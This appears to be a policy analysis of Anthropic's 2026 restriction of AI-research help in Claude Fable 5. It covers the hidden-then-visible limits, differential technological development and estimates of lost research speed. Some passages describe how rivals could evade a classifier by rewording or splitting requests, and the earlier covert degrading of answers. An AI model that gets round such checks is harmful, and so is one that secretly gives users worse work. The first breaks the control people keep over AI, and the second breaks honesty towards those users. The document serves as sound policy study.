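# Does withholding AI research help from outsiders slow the frontier or concentrate it?

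## What is AI research uplift, and why would a lab withhold it?

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write training code, look for bugs in it, propose experiments and help interpret the results. A company can give its own researchers free use of its best model for this work and refuse the same help to outsiders who want to build large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon withdrew the covert form of the policy. Supporters of such a policy say it keeps dangerous progress from speeding up everywhere. Critics answer that the most advanced company continues as before while its competitors fall further behind.

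AI research uplift is how much faster someone does AI research with a given model than with the best alternative available to them. Suppose a project would take a team ten months unaided, six with the second-best model it can get, and five with the best. The best model halves the unaided time, but its uplift for this team is only the reduction from six months to five, because the team could still use the second-best model if it lost access to the best.

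In this report, the frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached, including in models used only inside one company. The restricting lab is the developer that withholds a model's research help from others while using that model itself. Outsiders are everyone the restriction covers, including rival labs, start-ups, academics and independent safety researchers.

When a lab blocks a request, it may have a weaker fallback model answer instead. With Fable 5, that model is Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The user may also find a substitute, meaning any other model that does the task well enough. Some substitutes are open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. Once those parameters are released,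 no company can take them back. Outsiders can also try distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities.

Anthropic explained why it withholds this help in the system card for Fable 5, the long document that describes the model's abilities and risks. As quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic cited the ability of recent models to speed up their own development, and added that a block built into the product avoids helping the people most willing to break the terms of service. The worry is that this speedup could compound, turning a small advantage in research speed into a large one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems assist AI research, which yields systems that are better at assisting it. They think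 the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents.

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, so the block also protects its business. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering technology towards safety, that established firms have often tried to suppress competitors with arguments about the public interest. Canada, for example, banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by dairy farmers. This doesn't make Anthropic's safety reason insincere, but a lab that cared only about market share would have reason to impose much the same block. The block by itself is therefore poor evidence of motive, and the safety argument has to be judged on its merits.

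### Differential technological development

The safety argument belongs to a family of ideas that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways in which humanity could destroy itself or its prospects, argues that a technology is probably impossible to stop if it is feasible and has large commercial potential. Imperfect enforcement of a ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating weapon, because a single breach could destroy humanity. People can, however, influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in which order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological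 weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology should come before many independent powers can build it.

One can delay a risky technology or advance a protective one, usually to change which arrives first. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in 2030 and a reliable defence against it in 2032. Delaying both by three years would still leave two years of exposure. Delaying only the dangerous capability by three years would put the defence first, as would bringing the defence forward to 2029 without delaying anything. A uniform slowdown may still be worth having, since it gives governments and researchers time to prepare, but it is not differential because it does not change the order of arrival.

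Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, expanded Bostrom's few paragraphs into a proposal for governments, funders and companies. They look across a whole portfolio of technologies for places where changing the relative timing would lower a specific risk. Their model is clean energy, where public effort brought forward a replacement for fossil fuels. Besides such lower-risk replacements, they count two other kinds of technology as protective. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, while defensive technologies limit the harm without changing it. In the chapter, Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, gives locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon as an example of the first kind and seat belts as an example of the second.

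Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach requires that somebody can foresee what a technology will do and that somebody can affect its timing. They claim only that both are "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one way to find options that then need wider scrutiny. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters for AI because its spread is well under way.

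The idea's main weakness is that it requires predicting which technologies will be protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that informed people disagree about this. A missile shield, for example, also lets a country attack first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's own paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth having early, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, though he has come to think it at least plausible that developing and using it for defence will prove essential. Sandberg adds that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge because their effects are many and indirect. Help with AI research is also general-purpose, since an assistant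 that can repair a failing training run can do so for a safety experiment or for a more powerful commercial model.

Nielsen is more favorable to partial bans than Bostrom was. Door locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. A restriction on AI research help could likewise be useful even if some people get around it, provided it causes delay in the right place.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, took the idea in another direction. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls for "d/acc", where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. He wanted more technology that favours defence, in forms that do not hand power to a central authority. He objected to the many plans for saving the world that give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope that it behaves well. In a follow-up,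 *d/acc* (2025), he argued that the central authority is often itself the source of the risk, citing the possibility that research funded by major governments caused the Covid pandemic.

Buterin did not think that decentralisation solves the problem of superintelligence. In the earlier essay he doubted that a balance among many AI developers would hold, since the strongest system might pull ahead very quickly. By 2025 he partly agreed with critics that, if superintelligence is only years away, building defences is too slow and somebody must also hold back the danger. If legal liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly signatures from several international bodies. The signatures would not be tied to any particular device,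 so nobody could authorise one company's machines without authorising everyone's. This is a common rule, a limit that binds every frontier lab including the one that proposes it, and it is nearly the opposite of what a restricting lab does.

### What a selective restriction would have to achieve

Differential technological development, as Bostrom and Sandbrink et al. define it, is mainly about which technologies get built. A lab that withholds research help from outsiders is also choosing who gets help building them. For example, a project to train large models faster would get full assistance inside the lab and weaker assistance outside it. If the most advanced risky work happens inside that lab, the restriction does not directly affect it.

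Bostrom's paper does leave room for selective restriction. Advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral, he wrote, unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they help by widening the lead over potential enemies. Applied to labs instead of countries, this is almost the whole argument for that policy. It also has the same problem, which is that it depends on who "we" are. Every lab is likely to identify itself as responsible, and Bostrom gives no test that anyone else could use to check.

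So the restriction counts as differential if it delays risky work more than protective work, or if it favours a developer that is actually safer than those it holds back. Either way, it must cause a delay. The argument then needs some combination of the following premises, all of which can be tested against evidence.

1. The withheld uplift is large. Outsiders would do AI research appreciably faster with the restricted model than with the fallback model or the best substitute.
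2. The loss lasts. Outsiders do not soon make it good by switching models, by distillation or by reaching the same capability themselves.
3. The delay falls more heavily on risky work than on protective work, once the work inside the restricting lab is counted as well.
4. The restricting lab is safer than the developers it delays, and it spends its extra lead on care instead of speed.

The restriction has little effect on anyone's research unless it causes a large and lasting loss of speed. If it does, a supporter needs only one of the last two premises, but the choice affects which policy to favor. Supporters who rely on the difference between kinds of work should want a narrow block, with exceptions for safety researchers. Exceptions are less necessary if the argument rests on the lab being more cautious than its rivals, but then supporters must explain why it is more cautious and what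 would keep it that way after its rivals fell behind.

Sandberg's chapter gives one reason to prefer having fewer developers, even if none is especially virtuous. The "unilateralist's curse" arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, their judgements vary, so the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one will wrongly decide to go ahead. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous step for a safe one, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With three developers, it is about 14 per cent. This only partly supports withholding research help, because a developer that arrives later may still take the same step. The benefit depends on somebody using the delay to learn that the step is dangerous or to build a defence.

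Sandberg's survey of past bans gives mixed evidence on whether the delay would last. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, costly and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the technology needs little equipment and is easily shared, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. Training a frontier model takes a very large computing facility, which would help a restriction last, but the restricting lab does not control its rivals' facilities. It can only withhold one source of advice and code, in a field where many parties badly want the result and several sell something similar. Sandberg's closest case may be the American attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, which largely failed because algorithms and code are so easy to share.

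### Three possible outcomes

A selective restriction could slow the frontier, lengthen the restricting lab's lead, or send outsiders to other models. These effects can happen together, though people on each side of the argument tend to talk as though only one will. The frontier is the position of the most advanced developer, and a lead is that developer's distance from the next one. The shift to other models partly determines how much outsiders slow down.

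Some invented figures show how the three fit together. Suppose the restricting lab is at the frontier, outsiders are six months behind, and both make twelve months of progress each year. In the year after the lab imposes its restriction, outsiders have weaker help and make only nine months of progress. They would have made eight if some of them had not switched to a good open-weight model. The lab makes eleven, because it gets fewer ideas from outside research than before. At the end of the year, the frontier is one month behind where it would have been, the lab's lead has grown from six months to eight, and some outsiders now use the open-weight model instead of the lab's.

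If the lab borrows nothing from outsiders and faces no pressure from them, it makes its full twelve months of progress, the frontier does not slow, and the lead grows to nine months. This is the critics' case. The restriction slows the frontier only if it slows the leader indirectly, by reducing spillover (progress at one developer that comes from research done by others) or racing (developing faster or less carefully than one would if rivals were not close). If a substitute matches the restricted model, outsiders lose almost no speed. The frontier and the lead then stay roughly as they were, and the main effect is that the restricting lab has fewer outside researchers among its users and less influence over what they do.

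How good or bad the middle outcome is depends on judgement as well as measurement. By Bostrom's reasoning, a longer lead for a responsible developer improves safety, while Buterin sees it as a danger in itself. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would prefer a single group to have a monopoly on highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or everyone to wait ten years for it. The groups included a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Delay for everyone won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The margins should not carry much weight, because the respondents were self-selected. The polls also offered a clean choice between a delay and a monopoly, but a restricting lab cannot promise the delay because its own research continues.

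## What have labs withheld from outside AI researchers so far?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms with identical parameters. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, automatic checks that detect requests in certain areas and stop the model from answering them at full strength. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists those areas as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work that would speed up frontier AI development.

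When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user saw a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the original system card paragraph on AI development, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the request or steer the model's internal workings.

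Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds data into the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (the software that spreads one training run over many chips) and chip design. It estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic, as Goldman reported, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because so few organisations train frontier models that a limit could affect all of them and still affect fewer than one customer in a thousand.

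Anthropic also announced at launch that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open-weight models, quoted the claim in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But a session with a hidden limit also involved no fallback, so it would presumably have counted towards the 95 per cent even though the user got worse answers.

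### Hidden limits and visible ones

Anthropic kept the limits hidden for about a day. On 10 June, after an outcry among researchers, it told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limits visible. It released a revised system card on 11 June. Under the new rules, when the classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the user sees which model answered. Programmers who use Fable 5 through the API (the interface that lets other software call the model) get a refusal with a reason and can set up a fallback model to answer instead.

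In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

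A classifier has to catch more requests when users are told about a limit than when the limit is hidden. Suppose a rival wants help with a training pipeline. If a notice appears every time the classifier catches the request, the rival can reword it, split it into innocent-looking pieces or present it as a student exercise, and learn from each attempt what gets through. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch the disguised requests too. Many honest requests look just like them, so a student who really is doing an exercise loses access to the better model. Under a hidden limit, the rival always gets an answer and can't easily tell a deliberately weak one from an ordinary mistake, so the classifier doesn't need to be as broad.

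This reasoning seems right about classifiers, but it leaves out how secrecy affects people whose queries the classifier never flags. Anyone who used Fable 5 for machine learning and got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had deliberately made it worse. A researcher who tested an idea with deliberately weakened code might also have blamed the idea for the poor result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought that visibly switching models on 0.3 per cent of queries would do far less harm than secretly interfering with 0.03 per cent while people worried that 3 per cent were affected.

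The visible version was somewhat less precise. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

### Anthropic's stated reason

To explain its safety reason, Anthropic referred readers to its February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the chance that the company's models contribute to a catastrophe. Section 6.1, little more than a page long, covers an indirect way this could happen. Even if Anthropic's own models are safe, building them may help other developers build similarly dangerous models sooner, without matching safeguards.

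Anthropic listed three ways this could happen. First, others can distil its models. Second, they can exploit leaked secrets or study the models to work out how Anthropic improved them. Third, Anthropic draws investment into the whole industry by showing that AI makes money, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to produce more.

None of these routes involves a customer asking Claude to help build a training pipeline. The June restriction therefore applied an existing worry to a fourth route, and Section 6.1 contains no estimate of how much help outsiders get that way. The restriction also does nothing about the investment route, which may well be the largest. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market flotation just over a week before it released Fable 5, and a successful flotation would publicize the profits in AI far more widely than any answer about training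 code.

Anthropic was also unsure in February whether faster AI progress is bad overall, and gave reasons on both sides in a footnote to Section 6.1. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, fewer chances to improve safeguards by trial and error, and less time for governments and the public to adapt. On the other hand, it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. With faster progress, highly advanced AI might also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the training most likely to produce dangerous goals. It might also arrive before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful, which could make progress even faster.

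Nearly all of this concerns the pace of the whole field, so it applies equally to Anthropic's own research. Only the point about democracies depends on who is doing the research. It could justify refusing help to a Chinese lab, and Understanding AI thought rivals in China were a particular worry behind the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later confirmed that the policy was aimed primarily at foreign adversaries, because contract terms and account bans barely restrain them. Concern about adversaries is a poor reason to refuse the same help to an American university. The classifiers mainly judge the content of a request, although Anthropic has since begun to consider how much it trusts the account, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

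The February report suggests why Anthropic does not slow itself as well. Anthropic argued there that a company at the frontier can work out practical safety methods for others to copy and can speak to policymakers with more credibility. If that is correct, the restriction reduces one of the harms of being at the frontier while letting Anthropic stay there. Any doubt about whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than harm is also a doubt about the argument for the restriction.

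In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its formal threshold for AI that dangerously automates research. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's own research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz noticed a tension between this finding and a policy that assumes the same model would give rivals real help. In November he went further in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objecting to Anthropic's decision that the latest version still falls below the threshold. The finding and the policy are compatible, because a model may be very useful without doubling anyone's pace, but the finding is not evidence that the withheld help is large.

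### Critics and a defender

Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling" and Anthropic anti-science, but he thought only its treatment of AI research was damaging. In the Interconnects post, he found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and intellectually consistent in doing so.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "shockingly hostile". According to Goldman, he also told his followers that "secret sabotage" gave new credibility to the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. If he is right, the episode harmed both Anthropic's reputation and the prospects of any later proposal for a common rule, which would depend on rivals and governments believing the lab that proposes it.

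In Goldman's article, Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist before leaving the company, worries that Fable 5 might refuse to help with cancer research and go "a bit dumb" on the AI part of a project on Alzheimer's disease. This seems a weak criticism of the limits on AI development, since few medical projects involve designing chips or pretraining a frontier model. It is a stronger criticism of the separate biology classifier, which is broad enough that Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable models for now.

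Some critics wanted more than visibility. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, proposed that the top lab stop using its best model for frontier research while everyone else keeps access.

Mowshowitz defended the restriction but called the secrecy a serious mistake. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety, competition or both, not to want anyone else to develop frontier models with Fable. He also argued that critics should have compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 rather than with the unrestricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic was never going to give everyone. In his view, a user who gets Opus for 5 per cent of requests is still better off than one who gets it for all of them.

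Mowshowitz's comparison works well for cybersecurity, because Anthropic at first considered Mythos-class models too dangerous to release when they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. It works less well for AI development. Anthropic said in the system card that it was uncertain how severe the risk of speeding up other developers was, and it seems unlikely that it would have kept Fable 5 off the market for that reason alone. The comparison is also about whether customers gain from the release. Even with the restriction in place, a rival lab could gain from it too, and the frontier could speed up.

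### The rules at the end of 2026

Anthropic has kept the restriction and extended it to more models, though it has become easier to overlook. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but the contents list has no counterpart to the June section explaining the limits on AI development. The current rules are in the customer help pages instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the limits apply to Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 (released on 9 November) and Opus 5.5, which is outside the Fable line.

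The current examples still include distributed training and chip design, but "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" has replaced pretraining pipelines. (A kernel here is a small program that makes a chip carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, as fast as possible.) Since both lists are only examples, this doesn't necessarily mean the restriction has become narrower.

The change in the fallback model is more important. In June, blocked requests about AI development went to Opus 4.8. They now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better across the board and which has no classifier for AI development. So the help Anthropic gives outsiders improves as it releases new models. It withholds the difference between its newest models and a somewhat older one, and outsiders can recover part of that difference by waiting.

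The limits on AI development differ from those on cybersecurity and biology in several ways. The table gives the rules for Fable models from Anthropic's help pages and its guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical blocked request | Building exploits or malware | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Distributed training, chip design, some kernels |
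| Reason in the programmers' guide | Could enable cyber harm | Could enable biological harm | Could help develop competing AI models |
| Fallback model | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Programme for vetted users | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Charge for a request blocked before any output | No | Yes | Yes |

The row of reasons shows that Anthropic defines the first two categories by the harm a request could do and the third by competition, citing its commercial terms. Those terms don't distinguish between a competitor with excellent safeguards and one with none, but the concern in the February report was specifically about developers whose safeguards fall short. A restriction that closely followed the safety reasoning would need some way to tell them apart.

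One option is to vet outside AI researchers, as Anthropic already does for applicants in other fields. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. It has no equivalent programme for AI research, even for safety researchers. Vetting AI researchers may be harder because help with AI research is so general-purpose, but the biomedical programme also has to deal with dual uses.

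To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some refused requests, but only in categories where it had measured few false positives as of September. That is encouraging after the warnings in June, though the measurement is Anthropic's own. The charges are a weak deterrent to a rich opponent. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), so a refused request of 10,000 tokens costs 8 cents, and a rival lab could make ten thousand such attempts for $800.

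Ordinary users can accidentally trigger the classifier because it checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. An engineer who asks a harmless question could be switched from Fable 5 to the weaker model partway through a task because of a file they have open. They will see a notice explaining what happened, and the conversation will stay on the weaker model until they change it back.

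Governments have limited access too, for other reasons. In June the American government suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and the model returned on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. At about the same time, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 organisations approved by the White House. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. This kept out most AI researchers, but only because it kept out nearly everyone. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a block like Anthropic's on AI research requests.

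### Contracts and unreleased models

Long before Fable 5, labs relied on contracts. OpenAI and Google have for years had clauses similar to Anthropic's ban on building competing models. These clauses cover the entire competing project, including the routine programming that no classifier for frontier development would catch. But they are hard to enforce, because the lab has to discover the breach, and by then the customer has had the help. Large companies with lawyers and reputations to protect may comply anyway, but the developers Anthropic most wanted to stop are the least likely to comply.

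A lab can also decline to release a model. This happens in a mild form with every new model, since staff use it first. Anthropic wrote in February that it had deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. The company had a longer-lasting example by August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month centred its analysis of misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) on Mythos 5 and an internal system it calls only "Model 2".

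A lab may keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to how fast outsiders do research, but doing so could still widen the gap between insiders and outsiders far more than the Fable 5 restriction does. Rivals can't get access to an unreleased model by rewording a request, and they have no outputs to distil. They also lose its help with everything from debugging to planning experiments. For example, a research project might take 100 days with the fallback model and 80 with the best one, which saves a fifth of the time on every task. Blocking the best model only on tasks that make up a tenth of the work would add two days to the outsiders' 80, while never releasing it would add 20.

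## How much research speed does a blocked user lose?

When Anthropic blocks a user's AI research request, the user can still turn to the fallback model or to another company's model. So the loss is the difference in research speed between the withheld model and the best substitute. Most published figures on AI and research speed come from comparisons with no AI, or with the much weaker AI of a few years ago, which give far bigger numbers.

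Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed when a tool accelerates only part of a job. Let *p* be the share of research time that AI can accelerate, and *a* the factor by which it speeds up that share. If research without AI has a speed of 1, then

speed = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*a*)

loss = 1 − (speed with the best substitute / speed with the withheld model)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can accelerate half of research time. The withheld model makes that half 3 times as fast, and the fallback makes it 2 times as fast. The overall speed is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5 with the withheld model and 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33 with the fallback, so the blocked user loses about 11 per cent of their speed. A project that would take twelve months unaided takes eight with the withheld model and nine with the fallback. Losing all AI help would reduce the user's speed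 by a third, which is three times the loss from switching to the fallback.

The loss in research speed depends heavily on the share of the work that AI can accelerate. In the table, only that share changes, and the invented factors of 3 and 2 stay the same.

| Share of research time AI can accelerate | Speed with withheld model | Speed with fallback | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.14 | 5% |
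| 50% | 1.50 | 1.33 | 11% |
| 75% | 2.00 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

All four rows assume that the user loses the withheld model for everything, but Anthropic's classifier blocks only some requests. If the blocked requests make up a fifth of the work that AI can accelerate, and that work is half of the total, the project takes 0.5 + 0.4/3 + 0.1/2 = 0.683 of the unaided time instead of 0.667. The user loses 2.4 per cent of their research speed, or about nine days in a year.

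A blocked user may also have a better substitute than the fallback, such as a model from OpenAI or Google, in which case these figures overstate the loss. The comparison with the fallback therefore gives the most a user could lose, provided the user is free to switch.

### When computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. A coding assistant might help someone write a training script in one hour instead of three, but it can't shorten the four days the run may then take. A user who is blocked from AI help therefore loses less research speed when experiments take longer to run.

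Large labs don't simply wait, of course. They run many experiments at once, and they can use extra thought to save computing power or extra computing power to save thought. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this. Software progress, meaning improvement that comes from better methods and not from bigger training runs, is proportional to

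(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If the block makes labour 11 per cent less productive and the lab keeps the same chips, progress slows by only about 6 per cent.

This formula gives the same percentage loss for a lab with many chips as for one with few, which is probably wrong at the extremes. If every experiment needs fixed amounts of labour and computing power, whichever is scarcer limits how fast research goes. A university group that queues for a shared cluster would then lose almost nothing from weaker coding help, while a lab with more chips than its researchers can keep busy would lose nearly the full 11 per cent.

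The discussion so far treats AI as a source of faster labour. A model that chooses better experiments also saves computing power, which matters most to people with few chips. The restriction could therefore hurt a group with little computing power much less than a rich lab if the group mainly wants code, or much more if it mainly wants advice.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

In June 2026, a few days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

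Neither figure measures research speed. The share of code that Claude writes measures delegation, and an engineer saves no time if checking the code takes as long as writing it would have. The eightfold increase is more informative, but it covers only coding, which is one part of the job. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.78. If half of the new code is padding, or small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the useful increase is fourfold and the overall speedup is 1.6. Both figures also use the years before 2025 as a baseline, so they don't show how much of the gain a user would keep after switching from Fable to Opus.

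Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they have become are no more reliable. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. That slowdown is out of date, because the models were several generations older than today's and METR's later studies, described below, find large gains. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

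METR made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6. In its review, METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. That possibility matters most for a restriction on customers, because a model can be worth withholding long before it can replace researchers.

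By August, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged that AI had substantially increased research speed, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

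Whether the speedup is 1.97 or 2.03 matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two, but not for a blocked user. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

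The most thorough evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, where a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, which uses an Anthropic index that combines model scores on many tests. Since October 2025 that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

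The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Most of the tests have clear answers, and AI models have improved fastest on tasks of that kind. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls that guess substantially uncertain.

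Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster, which is also its reason for blocking research requests. The redactions therefore hide the best evidence on whether the blocked help is worth much. The case for acceleration is also weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. Mowshowitz still finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, and notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

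Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but doubts that AI deserves most of the credit. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection concerns computing power for experiments. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas go untested. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic bought chips in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half. In Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both labour and research computing power doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent.

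This also affects how much we can infer about the compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace through better labour while its computing power grew no faster than before. If so, the strictest bottleneck views, which hold that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips, must be wrong. The argument is weaker if Anthropic also moved more chips to research during that time, as Tadepalli suspects. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later, once labour has outgrown computing power by more.

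METR's figures put a rough upper limit on how much speed a blocked lab could lose. If Anthropic works at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised its pace by a factor of about 1.8. Without the AI help it has gained since the earlier period, Anthropic would lose about 44 per cent of its current speed. On Tadepalli's account, AI's factor is below 1.5 and the loss would be less than a third. But outsiders whose requests go to Opus 5 lose only the latest part of that improvement, because they keep a model far better than anything Anthropic had in 2024 or most of 2025. A similar lab that fell back to Opus 5 should therefore lose a good deal less than 44 per cent.

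### Tests that hide the gap between models

Comparing the withheld model's scores with its fallback's on ordinary tests is an unreliable way to measure the latest part of the improvement, because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of these tests. If both models solve 98 per cent of the problems, the test shows no gap even if one of them is much more useful on hard research.

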